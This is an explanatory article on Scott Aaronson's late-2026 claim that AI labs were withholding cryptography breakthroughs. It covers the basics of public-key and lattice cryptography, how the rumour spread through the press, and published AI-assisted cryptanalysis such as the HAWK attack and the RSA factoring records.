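# How AI labs and cryptographers answered Scott Aaronson's claim of undisclosed cryptography breakthroughs

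## What does a reader need to know about encryption to follow the dispute?

In late November 2026, the quantum computing researcher Scott Aaronson wrote on his blog that AI labs were almost certainly holding unpublished results that weaken cryptography, the mathematics that keeps payments, messages and software updates secure. Over the next ten days, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an attack on one family of encryption systems, and the US government urged everyone to move to that family faster. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) then confirmed in a joint statement that their researchers had found weaknesses in other cryptography that protects the internet. To understand why these events don't contradict each other, readers need to know which mathematical problem and what kind of attack each announcement concerned.

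### Easy in one direction, hard in the other

The oldest kind of encryption uses a single secret key both to lock a message and to unlock it. Modern versions such as the AES cipher are fast and very strong. But the sender and receiver need the same key before they start, and an eavesdropper can copy anything they send over an open network, including the key (Cintas, 2026, *Post-Quantum Cryptography, Explained*).

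Public-key cryptography, invented in the 1970s, avoids this problem. Each party has a public key, which anyone may see, and a private key, which the owner keeps secret. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the private key can decrypt it. The owner can also sign a message with the private key, and anyone can check that digital signature with the public key. When a browser opens a secure page, it uses public-key methods to check that the site is genuine and to agree on a shared secret with it. A cipher like AES then encrypts the data they exchange.

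The two keys are mathematically related, so in principle anyone could compute the private key from the public one. The private key is secure only if that computation takes too long to be practical. The usual example is multiplication. Most people can work out 61 × 53 = 3,233 on paper in under a minute, but someone given only 3,233 has to search for the two factors. A computer can multiply two three-hundred-digit primes in a tiny fraction of a second, but nobody has published a way for ordinary computers to recover those primes from the product in a useful amount of time.

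Nobody has proved that public-key encryption can't be broken efficiently, so no theorem rules out a claim like Aaronson's. For many public-key systems, cryptographers can show that an efficient attack would also solve a particular mathematical problem efficiently, but how hard that problem is remains an open question, as Hurst (2026) points out in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*. Confidence in these systems comes from decades in which able people tried to break them and failed. Bryan (2026) goes further in *Is public-key encryption in danger of collapse?*, an essay on a philosophy-of-physics blog, and calls the whole system "remarkably precarious" now that people are using language models on such problems.

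The computer scientist Recht (2026) explains in *Your Bank Account Remains Secure* that the security of public-key encryption does not depend on whether P equals NP, the most famous question in computer science. P is, roughly, the set of problems that a computer can solve efficiently, and NP is the set whose answers it can check efficiently. Most researchers believe that the two differ. Factoring could turn out to be easy even if they do, so a proof that they differ would not show that any key now in use is secure.

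### Factoring, discrete logarithms and lattices

RSA, which dates from 1977, depends on the difficulty of factoring. The key's owner multiplies two large secret primes and publishes the product, which is commonly 2,048 bits long, or about 617 decimal digits.

Elliptic-curve cryptography depends on the difficulty of the discrete logarithm problem. A fixed rule "adds" two points on a suitable curve to give a third. The owner picks a secret number k, takes an agreed starting point and adds together k copies of it. The result is the public key. This is quick even when k is enormous, because repeated doubling reduces the work to a few hundred steps. Working back from the public key to k is the discrete logarithm problem, and it is much harder. On a 256-bit curve, the best published method for ordinary computers needs about 2^128 steps, far beyond any existing machine. RSA needs a key of roughly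 3,072 bits to give comparable protection.

Elliptic curves became popular because their keys are short. The cryptography engineer Valsorda (2026) writes in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* that web connections that have not yet moved to anything newer mostly use two roughly 256-bit curves, P-256 and Curve25519. A larger standard curve, P-384, leaves a wider security margin. Bitcoin's signatures also use a 256-bit curve, so anyone who could work out a private key from its public key could spend the owner's coins.

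Latt-based encryption has come into everyday use more recently. A lattice is a regular grid of points, like the corners of the squares on graph paper, but in hundreds of dimensions. The task is to start from a spot close to some grid point and find that point. This is easy to do by eye on graph paper, but no one knows an efficient method in several hundred dimensions. Most lattice systems use a version of this problem called "learning with errors", or LWE. It starts with a long list of linear equations in several hundred unknowns, with a small random error added to each result. School algebra could find the unknowns if the results were exact, but the errors turn the problem into finding the nearest grid point. The unknowns are the private key, and the slightly wrong equations are the public key.

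The coefficients in those equations may be structured or unstructured, and much of the later argument depends on the difference. An unstructured system with 512 unknowns and 512 equations has a table of 512 × 512 = 262,144 independent coefficients. In a structured system, the table splits into square blocks, and each row of a block after the first is a shifted copy of the row above, apart from some changes of sign. If the blocks are 256 by 256, the first rows of the four blocks determine the whole table, so 1,024 numbers replace 262,144. This structure makes keys smaller and computation faster.

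The drawback of structured lattices is a regularity that an attacker might exploit. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, notes that the most practical known attacks ignore this structure. Whether they will always have to do so is another open question. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of cryptographers, describes unstructured lattices in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) as less efficient but perhaps offering fewer avenues for attack. Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, recalls asking "why dance on the ledge?" when the US government's standards agency settled on structured lattices. He would have accepted the larger keys that unstructured lattices require, and says he never got an answer that fully made sense to him.

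### Quantum computers and the replacement standards

A quantum computer processes information in quantum states, which gives it shortcuts on problems that have the right kind of pattern. The National Institute of Standards and Technology has described such a machine as sifting through a vast number of possible solutions very quickly, a common but misleading picture that the banner of Aaronson's blog warns against. Factoring and discrete logarithms both have the right kind of pattern, and in 1994 Peter Shor published an algorithm that uses it to solve them. The algorithm runs in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the key's length. A large enough quantum computer would therefore break both RSA and elliptic-curve encryption at the key sizes people use today, but Shor's algorithm does not solve lattice problems.

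No machine of that size exists, and people disagree about whether one is coming. Recht (2026), in *Cryptopocalypse*, doubts anyone will ever build one and says engineers have yet to factor a number larger than 15 on quantum hardware without arranging the answer beforehand. Aaronson takes the prospect much more seriously. In April, *Aaronson Warns* (Ivezic, 2026) reported his warning that hardware specialists now expect a code-breaking machine by around 2029. Governments have a reason to act before the question is settled, because an adversary can record encrypted traffic today and decrypt it later. Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, observes that some secrets would still do damage if exposed a decade from now.

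The standards agency NIST therefore began selecting replacements in 2015, assessed 82 algorithms from 25 countries and issued the first three finished standards in August 2024 (NIST 2024). These post-quantum systems run on ordinary computers and are designed to resist attacks by quantum computers as well. ML-KEM lets two parties agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA makes digital signatures. Both use structured lattices. The third standard, SLH-DSA, also makes signatures but relies on different mathematics. NIST meant it as a backup in case ML-DSA proves vulnerable.

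The move from RSA and elliptic curves to such systems, called migration, was well under way but uneven by late 2026. According to Ryan, most web servers and browsers, including Chrome and Safari, support ML-KEM, as do the messaging services Signal and iMessage. ML-DSA has spread more slowly because a forger has to break a signature while people still trust it, whereas an attacker can record encrypted messages now and decrypt them later. Browsers commonly combine ML-KEM with an elliptic curve in a hybrid, which stays secure as long as either part does.

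Separating today's encryption from tomorrow's is therefore harder than it sounds. Ben-Sasson (2026), in *Will AI really defeat cryptography?*, told Newsweek's readers that Anthropic's lattice papers concerned "not the current puzzles" but a new generation still being designed. He is right that RSA and elliptic curves were not the target, but many phones already use one of the new puzzles every day.

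### What "broken" can mean

Headline writers may call an encryption system broken when someone has found an algorithm that breaks it faster in theory, an attack that works on real keys, an attack that works only on a quantum computer, or a bug in one company's software. These pose very different risks to anyone's bank account.

Theorists rate an algorithm by its asymptotic speed, which is how fast the number of steps grows as the problem gets larger and larger. This rating doesn't determine how many steps the algorithm takes at any particular size. In an invented example, two methods attack the same system, and n is the size of the problem. Method A takes 2^(0.3n) steps, which is exponential. Method B takes 2^((log2 n)^3) steps, which is quasi-polynomial, meaning that this number grows faster than any fixed power of n but much more slowly than an exponential.

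| Problem size n | Steps for method A | Steps for method B | Cheaper method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | about 2^307 | 2^1000 | A |
| 4,096 | about 2^1229 | 2^1728 | A |
| 16,384 | about 2^4915 | 2^2744 | B |

A and B take the same number of steps near n = 6,900. Above that, B takes fewer, by an ever larger margin, and a theorist would be right to call it the better algorithm and perhaps a major discovery. But B doesn't make a key of size 1,024 any less secure. The fastest attack on that key is still A, which takes 2^307 steps, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe (about 2^266). Even at size 16,384, where B takes far fewer steps than A, it still takes too many for anyone to run.

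A galactic algorithm is one that outperforms its rivals only on inputs too large ever to occur. CIRG used the word "galactic" to describe the attack in Anthropic's lattice papers as it stood on 30 November.

Some crossovers come at sizes people actually use. The method for multiplying whole numbers that Arnold Schönhage and Volker Strassen published in 1971 becomes faster than older methods somewhere between 10,000 and 100,000 digits. It doesn't help with a 617-digit RSA key, but it is useful to people who compute with much longer numbers. A galactic result can also become practical over time. Low-density parity-check codes, a way of correcting errors in transmitted data, were too demanding for the computers of the 1960s but are now used in ordinary wireless equipment. Aaronson likewise says that the constants that inflate an algorithm's running time "can be and very often are improved".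 An asymptotic result is therefore weak evidence about whether today's keys can be broken, though it is rather better evidence about where researchers should keep looking.

The same distinction applies to the rumour that most alarmed people after Aaronson's post. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Rumors of AI Cryptography Breakthrough Spark Frenzy* (2026) describes it as a rumour of an AI breakthrough in factoring. A polynomial-time factoring algorithm for ordinary computers would be momentous because longer keys would no longer protect RSA. Doubling the key length would multiply the attacker's work only by a fixed factor. But the algorithm might not be usable at once. If factoring an n-bit key took n^3 steps, a 2,048-bit key would fall after about 2^33 steps, which would take seconds. If it took n^20 steps, the attack would need 2^220 steps, far more than the roughly 2^112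 that standard estimates give for known methods.

Whether an attack needs a quantum computer is separate from whether it is galactic. Shor's algorithm is efficient in theory and would be efficient on real RSA keys, but it has gone unused for 32 years because no one has built a quantum computer capable of running it at that scale. Anthropic's lattice algorithm would need both a quantum computer and, at present, an impossible number of steps. A classical attack runs on ordinary computers, so anyone who had one that worked at real key sizes could use it immediately, limited only by the cost of computing time.

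Weaknesses in the mathematics of encryption matter more to this dispute than bugs, the most familiar kind of security failure. A programmer can take a sound algorithm and write code that leaks the private key. The vendor then ships an update, and other products that use the same algorithm are unaffected. A mathematical weakness affects every product that uses the system, and the only lasting fix is to replace the system. Anthropic and OpenAI said the findings they confirmed on 5 December were in "the underlying mathematics", which is why the official advice was to speed up migration rather than install a patch. But replacing cryptography in a hurry can easily introduce bugs. Four days earlier, when only the lattice papers were public, Ryan had told users of ML-KEM to do nothing for the moment, because they were more likely to expose their data through a hasty mistake than through Anthropic's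 algorithm.

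## What did Aaronson claim, and on what grounds?

Scott Aaronson is a professor of computer science at the University of Texas at Austin. He works on computational complexity, the study of how many steps it takes to solve a problem, and especially on what quantum computers could and could not do. When the podcast host Filan (2023) interviewed him, Aaronson was spending a year at OpenAI as a visiting scientist, working on the theory of AI safety. He has kept his blog for 21 years and makes a point of answering questions that readers leave under his posts.

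### What he wrote, day by day

The public affair began with a comment on 24 November about rumours that an AI lab had found a fast way to factor large numbers. Aaronson later described his part as refusing to lie when commenters asked him directly.

The next day Aaronson addressed the subject in a post, *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026). Most of it concerns new theorems, but he gave cryptography a few paragraphs towards the end because people had been "hounding" him about it. He first predicted that the flood of AI mathematics would bring new algorithms, some of which "will break currently deployed cryptosystems". Then, in a sentence that spread widely, he wrote that he was "virtually certain, from multiple reliable sources" that the labs were withholding "one or more bombshells in that area".

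Aaronson immediately qualified this, saying that until he saw details or heard directly from someone at a lab, he felt "much, much less confident about the specific nature of those bombshells". He worried that the exact statements had been garbled as they passed from person to person, as in a game of Telephone. He said he had nothing for readers who wanted to know whether ECDSA, the elliptic-curve signature method that Bitcoin has used, was broken, and that they should look elsewhere.

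Aaronson uses "bombshell" for any result that astonishes theorists, whether or not it endangers anyone's data, so the word is less alarming on his blog than it would be in a newspaper. On 8 November, in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) had remarked that he couldn't possibly write a post on "each and every bombshell" in mathematics and computer science.

Aaronson (2026) gave his firmest statement in *Every call* on 27 November, the day after Thanksgiving, written as a comic phone conversation with a financial newsletter writer named Rich Midwit. He said he had "specific information" that the labs would soon release "a major breakthrough in theoretical cryptanalysis" that would not put any deployed system in imminent danger. He wished he could say more but couldn't on the record. He had also heard "endless rumors" about what else the labs might have,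 including breaks that would be immediately dangerous if real. He took those rumours seriously but had no "specific, actionable information" about them.

America 2.0's *Has RSA encryption been broken?* (2026), a running tracker of the claims, describes this as Aaronson narrowing what he had written two days earlier. He did rule out imminent danger from the result he knew about, but he also became more definite, because he now had information about its character and expected to see it published soon.

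Three days later Aaronson could be more open, because the title of Anthropic's lattice paper had leaked. He wrote that the attack in the paper was the development he had been trying to describe the week before. He gave three reasons why it was no imminent danger: it needs a quantum computer, its constants are huge, and the lattice systems in use are apparently not deployed on their own. He still had only "a huge number of rumors" about anything worse, and he could not entirely dismiss them. He compared the situation to a bag that he was almost certain held a cat, because he had heard meowing from it. He had also heard that the bag held venomous snakes and live Ebola, and he didn't know how much to believe that.

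Aaronson did not say when he learned that the undisclosed breakthrough was a lattice result. His wording suggests that he was still unsure on 25 November but knew at least what kind of result to expect by 27 November. On 30 November he still had not read the paper, and he wrote on the assumption that its result was correct.

### How "bombshells" became factoring

Aaronson doesn't claim in either of his posts that week that a lab can factor large numbers quickly. The first doesn't mention factoring or RSA. In the second, the caller wants to hear about RSA, and Aaronson answers with the theoretical breakthrough and the unverified rumours.

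Press reports misstated Aaronson's position in both directions. BigGo Finance's *Rumors Swirl That AI Has Cracked RSA* (2026) attributed the factoring story to him, reporting that he had cited multiple sources for the possibility that OpenAI or Anthropic could factor large integers in polynomial time on ordinary computers. It appeared about seven hours after the post in which he declined to vouch for the nature of the results. By the evening of 27 November, other articles were overstating his doubts. EconoTimes' *Aaronson Rejects Rumors of Practical RSA-Breaking Factoring Method* (2026) said he had rejected the story, and Schock (2026), in *KI-Labore halten laut Aaronson Krypto-Durchbrüche zurück*, a German article written with AI tools, repeated a report by The Next Web that he had expressly withdrawn it. But in *Every call* he had just written that he was "forced" to take rumours of dangerous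 breaks seriously. The Defiant's *Aaronson Qualifies Unverified AI Factoring Rumors* (2026) accurately described him as qualifying the rumours.

The source of the factoring detail is uncertain. America 2.0 traced the speculation to posts on X in October and found no named source for it. BigGo Finance reported that the detail may have come from six AI-generated mathematics papers from Google Research. Charles Guillemet, chief technology officer of Ledger, which makes hardware wallets for cryptocurrency, pointed out that these papers contain no faster way to factor. They concern the number field sieve, the best published method for factoring large numbers on ordinary computers. Earlier estimates of its running time depended on unproven assumptions. The papers remove those assumptions but don't change the number of steps an attacker needs. Someone who heard only that AI had "proved a running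 time for factoring" could easily have exaggerated the result when repeating it.

Another possible source of the rumour about a polynomial classical algorithm for factoring is Anthropic's quasi-polynomial quantum algorithm for structured lattices. A few careless retellings could turn one into the other, which is the kind of damage Aaronson feared. This is a guess, and some of the talk may have had a different origin, because Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed on 5 December that they had found other weaknesses.

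### Four claims with different support

Aaronson's claim had at least four parts, and he was much more confident in some than in others. Much of the confusion came from people believing or dismissing the claim as a whole.

| Part of the claim | How sure he was | What he relied on |
|---|---|---|
| The labs hold at least one unpublished result that matters for codebreaking | "Virtually certain" on 25 November | Several sources he did not name |
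| The result is a fast way to factor | Not asserted in either post | Rumours he could not trace |
| It endangers systems now in use | No, for the result he knew about; open, for anything else | Specific information for the first, rumour and inference for the second |
| The labs will publish it soon | Stated without a hedge on 27 November, for the theoretical result only | Specific information |

Joining "virtually certain" from the first row to "factoring" in the second produces a claim that neither post contains. Newsroom America, summarising *MIT Technology Review*, describes the story forming this way over a few days. The summary also names Anthropic and OpenAI as the labs Aaronson was virtually certain about. His sentence refers only to "the AI labs", though those two are the labs he discusses in the rest of the post.

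The two statements in the third row are compatible, although they look contradictory. On 25 November Aaronson wrote that some new algorithms "will break currently deployed cryptosystems", and on 27 November he wrote that the coming breakthrough threatens nothing deployed. The first was a forecast about AI mathematics in general, for which he gave no date, and the second was about one result. They would be compatible even if both were about the same result, because ML-KEM is already in everyday use, and a galactic quantum attack on the problem behind it would break a deployed system in the theorist's sense while leaving every user as safe as before. Aaronson was writing partly for theorists and did not explain this until the second post, so he caused some of the alarm in between.

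### Sources he could not name

For the first and fourth parts, readers had to rely on Aaronson's word that people he trusted had told him. There are good reasons to think such people exist. In April, in *Quantum computing bombshells that are not April Fools*, Aaronson mentioned an "early heads-up" about new estimates of how large a code-breaking quantum computer would have to be. One estimate cut the figure from millions of physical qubits, the basic components of such a machine, to about 25,000. So researchers do tell him about results before publishing them, and the results turn out to be real. Aaronson also noted on 30 November that many cryptographers, among them the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Charles Hoskinson, had been briefed on the lattice work, so a fair number of people could have talked about it.

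The briefings also make agreement among "multiple" sources weaker evidence, however. Suppose three sources are each wrong one time in five. If they are independent, all three will be wrong together only once in 125 times, but if they are all repeating what one person told them, they will be wrong together one time in five, as often as a single source. Cryptographers who attended the same briefing are closer to the second case. Aaronson seems to have been aware of the problem, because he wrote that he couldn't trace the "chain of custody" of the more frightening rumours.

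His remark on 25 November about waiting to hear "directly from someone at a lab" implies that he did not yet have a first-hand account he was willing to rely on for the details. This may be why he was so sure that something existed but so unsure what it was. A short message like "They have something big in cryptography" is more likely to survive being passed along than "A quasi-polynomial quantum algorithm for module lattices of small rank".

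Others reported hearing similar things, including Andrew Curran, who comments on AI on X, and Aran Nayebi, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. Their reports make it less likely that Aaronson misunderstood a single conversation. But they are weak evidence that the rumours were true, since outsiders could not tell whether the three men had heard from different people.

Schock also reports that trusted sources told Aaronson several companies had set their newest internal models to work on important cryptographic systems. This is plausible, but it is a much weaker claim, because a lab can attack a system for months without success.

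### The inference from a season of theorems

In *Every call*, Aaronson also gave two reasons, based on public knowledge, for taking the worse rumours seriously. The first was that many earlier rumours about mathematical breakthroughs at the labs had proved correct. The second was that it would be "*astonishing* good luck" if every cryptographic protocol in use survived the arrival of superhuman AI mathematicians "without a scratch".

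The results behind Aaronson's claim began on 6 October, when OpenAI released 372 in one day. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, reported that one was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns the difficulty of finding even approximate answers to certain problems. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had been working towards a proof for as long as he had known her. The pace increased in November. On 20 November, Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, reported that the mathematician Levent Alpöge had used Anthropic's models to prove the generalised Riemann Hypothesis, with 17.4 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean.

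Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP differs from VNP, an algebraic analogue of the P versus NP question. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, explained that the proofs show the permanent is far harder to compute than the determinant, a similar-looking formula on a square table of numbers. The number of additions and multiplications needed for the determinant grows as a fixed power of the table's size, but no fixed power is enough for the permanent. On the evening of 24 November, OpenAI settled the exact exponent for multiplying matrices and the number of operations needed for the Fourier transform, a basic tool of signal processing. Aaronson wrote the "bombshells" post the next day.

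These results have different implications for cryptography. Some are lower bounds, which prove that no method can be faster than a certain speed. Codebreakers need upper bounds, which are actual algorithms. VP ≠ VNP is a lower bound, and Aaronson observed that it is a step towards proving P ≠ NP, which would open the first possibility of proving modern cryptography secure. The Fourier result contains both kinds. Its faster method replaces a factor of log N with roughly the square root of log N, so for a million data points it saves a factor of about four and a half, ignoring constants. That is remarkable after sixty years without progress, but attacks on real keys require far larger savings.

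The Riemann proof doesn't supply a factoring method either, though Newsroom America reports that *MIT Technology Review* counted it among the advances that made the rumours more credible. America 2.0 notes that theorems about how the primes are distributed have mainly helped people prove how fast existing factoring methods run.

The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis is the result that should worry cryptographers most. This long-standing hypothesis says that certain logic puzzles take exponential time to solve, and it was widely believed because nobody had found a faster method. Algorithms from OpenAI and Anthropic showed it to be false. But according to America 2.0, researchers at MIT describe the new algorithms as only "slightly subexponential", and they don't apply to factoring. Aaronson lowered his confidence that P ≠ NP only from 97% to 95%, then raised it to 96% after the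 VP ≠ VNP result.

The best case for his inference rests on what the models can do rather than on any particular theorem. The main reason to trust RSA and elliptic curves is that attacks on them have failed for so long. But able mathematicians had also failed for decades to settle the Unique Games Conjecture and the Riemann hypothesis, and then AI settled both within two months. A long record of human failure is therefore weaker evidence that a cryptosystem is secure than it was in September.

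Still, several of the autumn's results confirmed what most experts already believed, as with the Riemann hypothesis and VP ≠ VNP. Matrix multiplication turned out to be harder than many had expected, with an exponent of 9/4 rather than 2. This record gives the belief that factoring is hard a decent chance of being right, if it is a belief of the same kind.

"Without a scratch" also means that even a minor weakness in one system would count as damage. If AI has an independent 10% chance of finding some weakness in each of ten systems, the chance that at least one is affected is about 65%. The chance for RSA in particular is still 10%, and any weakness found may be far from a usable attack. Aaronson's argument makes it likely that AI will eventually find a weakness in some system. It cannot establish that a lab has already found one, so he needed his sources for that claim.

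Schock reports a further inference by Aaronson that appears in neither of the two posts. Cryptography was missing from OpenAI's large collection of AI-written mathematics, and Aaronson reportedly took this as a sign that the company might be holding results back. A lab that had found something dangerous would leave such a gap, but the gap would also exist if OpenAI's models had attacked RSA and failed.

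## What had the labs already made public about AI and codebreaking?

Other companies, mainly Anthropic and Google, had been publishing AI work on codebreaking since July, whatever OpenAI left out of its October collection. When Aaronson wrote about "bombshells", cryptographers had already seen AI models make a proposed signature scheme unviable, help to set two factoring records and make obsolete RSA keys easier to attack. None of these results let attackers break the keys that browsers and banks use.

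### HAWK and AES

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, published on 28 July 2026, describes two attacks that the company's researchers found with Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not yet released to the public. The more important attack was on HAWK, a signature scheme that uses structured lattices. NIST was considering HAWK as an additional post-quantum standard and had advanced it to the third round in May. Human reviewers had examined the scheme for two years. Mythos found a better attack in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000, supervised by someone who was not a lattice specialist.

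HAWK's designers had supplied a deliberately small version, HAWK-256, as a target for codebreakers. Anthropic cut the expected work of recovering a HAWK-256 key from 2^64 steps to 2^38. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the released code takes about three hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server. The two sizes meant for real use still required far more computation than anyone could carry out. Anthropic's estimate for HAWK-512 fell from 2^150 basic operations to 2^108, about four trillion times fewer, and its estimate for HAWK-1024 fell from 2^288 to 2^182.

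Anthropic summarised this as cutting HAWK's key strength in half, which slightly overstates the result. The exponents for the full-size versions fall by about 28% and 37%. The attack roughly halves a quantity inside the calculation that largely determines how much computation the attack needs. It remains exponential and does not apply to ML-KEM, ML-DSA or lattice cryptography in general.

It was still enough to make HAWK's designers withdraw the scheme on 29 July. They could have restored the lost security by doubling the parameters, but HAWK's main attraction was its efficiency, and they judged that the larger version would not be competitive. Qtonic Quantum (2026) counted about 17 hours between Anthropic's message to NIST's public mailing list and the withdrawal, with a cryptographer replying after about five hours that the result was correct. But Anthropic had already told the designers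 in June, and it also gave advance copies to the US government and industry partners. This was an easy case for coordinated disclosure because nobody was using HAWK yet.

Anthropic's other July result concerned AES-128, a version of the AES cipher that scrambles data in ten rounds. Codebreakers often attack versions with fewer rounds to see how much safety margin the full cipher has. Mythos made the best attack on seven rounds 200 to 800 times faster. An attacker would still need about 2^105 chosen messages encrypted under one secret key, which would take more than a trillion years to get at a trillion messages a second. The attack doesn't work on the full cipher, and no software had to change.

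Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, assessed both results the next day on his blog, Cryptography Engineering. He considered the HAWK result "very meaningful" because the scheme had a real chance of becoming a standard, but he considered the AES result only "a small increment in our knowledge". He was concerned that the HAWK attack was so ordinary, since specialists already had all the tools for it but had not applied them thoroughly enough.

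Green also expected AI to make more progress against public-key systems than against ciphers like AES. A cipher's designer can make it as messy as they like, but a public-key system needs a tidy mathematical problem with a secret shortcut. In Green's view, too few people have studied those problems, even the one behind RSA, for anyone to be certain that no good attack remains. Aaronson drew a similar inference in November. But Green thought the timing was nearly ideal, because the world was already replacing its public-key cryptography and could test the new systems as it went.

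### Finding a result and knowing that it is right

Anyone could check the HAWK attack by running the code and seeing whether it produced a working key. The AES attack takes far too much computation to run, so Anthropic tested its components separately and calculated the total. Two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident in the method, which Mythos had found in about a week. Even then, Green was unsure how real the speed-up was. In his experience, models are better at producing results that look right than results that are right, and he said that checking them was the new bottleneck.

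For weeks at a time, a lab may have a result that a model has written down, without anyone knowing yet whether it is true. A person who hears about it then and passes on the rumour is being honest, but the result may turn out to be false.

Anthropic also wrote in July that it had further results in progress. Mythos had recovered keys from a 13-round version of LEA, a 24-round cipher for low-power devices, in under an hour on a desktop computer. It had also broken six of the 32 rounds of another cipher, Serpent, and made small improvements to attacks on three other designs. Anthropic hoped to publish the details later and said that it had begun to audit more schemes. So by November, the weakest reading of Aaronson's claim, that a lab was holding unpublished cryptanalysis, was already public knowledge. His word "bombshells" implied something much stronger than these attacks on cut-down ciphers.

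In its July post, Anthropic described the HAWK and AES attacks as the strongest it had to date. If that was accurate, any stronger result at Anthropic that Aaronson's sources were talking about in November was less than four months old. The company also asked what researchers should do if a model found a weakness with immediate real-world consequences, and said that universities, governments and industry would all have to help answer.

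Outsiders could measure some of this progress. A week earlier, researchers from ETH Zurich, Anthropic and several other institutions had released CryptanalysisBench, a set of 191 codebreaking tasks. According to The Hacker News, the five models tested broke 65% to 86% of the schemes in the easier tier and six to 12 full-strength schemes in the harder one. *Measuring LLMs' Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis* (2026), a post on security writer Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, called the results early but "definitely something to watch".

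### Daniel Simon's lattice algorithm

A preprint that appeared on 6 August had given people another reason to wait for details. In it, Daniel Simon, a cryptographer at Amazon Web Services, claimed a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for the dihedral coset problem. Earlier researchers had linked this abstract problem to lattices, so an efficient solution might have undermined the mathematics behind ML-KEM. Simon is well known in the field because a quantum algorithm he devised in the early 1990s led Peter Shor to the one that factors large numbers.

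Ivezic (2026), in *Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems*, called Simon's claim the most credible theoretical challenge to lattice cryptography in two decades. He also pointed out that it bore most directly on unstructured lattices, so the more cautious choice that Aaronson had favoured would not have protected against it. Simon had labelled the paper a preliminary draft, and several proofs were only sketches. The Quantum Insider reported in *Amazon Researcher Claims Quantum Algorithm Could Challenge PQC Foundations* that the paper contained no attack on any standard and no estimate of the quantum hardware required.

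Ivezic expected verification to take months, but it took nine days. Specialists working together online soon found gaps in two of the main steps, and on 15 August Aparna Gupte, Seyoon Ragavan and Mark Zhandry published a proof that the algorithm does not solve the problem. Their objection applied to the algorithm itself as well as Simon's analysis, so a better proof could not rescue it. They released a version that the proof checker Lean can verify. Ragavan was one of two people whose private communications Simon had cited to support his final step. The blogger fprox (2026) added "update: No!" to the title of *Is Some Lattice-Based Post-Quantum Cryptography Broken?* Simon responded in a note and a revised draft in October, but Gupte and her colleagues did not withdraw their result.

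Yilei Chen had made a similar claim in 2024, which failed within days. Neither claim came from an AI lab, and one researcher's mistake is no evidence against another's proof. But by the autumn of 2026, proposed quantum attacks on lattices had a poor record, even when they came from serious researchers. Simon's reputation led people to read his paper carefully, and they found that it was wrong. In November, Aaronson's readers had no paper to check and could rely only on reputation.

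### Two factoring records

RSA Security, the company founded by the inventors of RSA, published a list of challenge numbers in 1991, each the product of two secret primes. The largest anyone had publicly factored by 2020 had 829 bits. On 3 September 2026 Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, posted a 130-digit number on X with the words "divides RSA-260". RSA-260 has 260 decimal digits, or about 862 bits, and anyone could check the claim by dividing RSA-260 by Lu's number.

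Lu at first said only that he had used "good old paper and pencil". Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* reported that he had apparently done it without AI. But six days after his first post, Lu published a technical account in which he described using AI. kjfriedo's Slovak summary of that account, *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*, explains that Cognition's Devin agents had helped him adapt existing open-source software to run on graphics chips (GPUs). The computation used about 4,900 GPU-days, worth some $414,000. Lu stressed that he had no new mathematical attack. He had made the most expensive stage of a known method about ten times cheaper.

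Stephen Weis of Anthropic broke the record again on 19 September by factoring RSA-896, an 896-bit number. Weis (2026) gives the number and its two prime factors in *RSA-896* and says he found them with Claude. Eisele (2026) reports in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* that the work took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, again using existing software that Claude had adapted. Ivezic (2026) adds in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* that the chips had been idle.

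Two records were set in 16 days, after six years without one. Even so, the usual formula for the running time of the number field sieve, the standard factoring method, suggests that records will not soon reach the keys in everyday use. The formula leaves out many practical details, so the figures in the middle column are rough.

| Size of number | Difficulty, if the 2020 record is 1 | Position before Aaronson's post |
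|---|---|---|
| 829 bits | 1 | Factored in 2020 |
| 862 bits | about 2.6 | Factored on 3 September 2026 |
| 896 bits | about 7 | Factored on 19 September 2026 |
| 1,024 bits | about 200 | Obsolete, and within reach of large GPU fleets |
| 2,048 bits | about 230 billion | Out of reach |

At the rate Weis achieved, a 1,024-bit key would take roughly 900 GPU-years, or about a month on 10,000 chips. Weis said that such keys are now vulnerable to many organisations with data centres full of GPUs. A 2,048-bit key would take about a trillion GPU-years. Better engineering can't make up that difference, because near the current record a tenfold cut in computation lets the attacker factor a number only about 80 bits longer. The September records therefore show how well AI agents can tune software, but they are very little evidence of whether any lab had found a faster way to factor.

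### Google's results on RSA

Google DeepMind came closer to new cryptanalysis. Kovacs (2026) reported on 9 November, in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, that its agents had worked with cryptographers to find two ways to reduce the resources needed to attack 1,024-bit RSA. One applies to forging signatures and the other to factoring keys. Keys of 2,048 bits and more remain secure. Organisations should have retired 1,024-bit keys long ago, so the findings mainly matter to those running old equipment.

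TechSpot's *Researchers forged RSA signatures without ever cracking the key* (2026) described in September a way to forge signatures without the private key. The technique is practical against 1,024-bit keys. In some uses, 2,048-bit and 4,096-bit keys also offer less protection than earlier estimates suggested, though that is far from being able to forge signatures with them. The result was published and affected key sizes people still rely on, but it attracted far less attention than the factoring rumour two months later.

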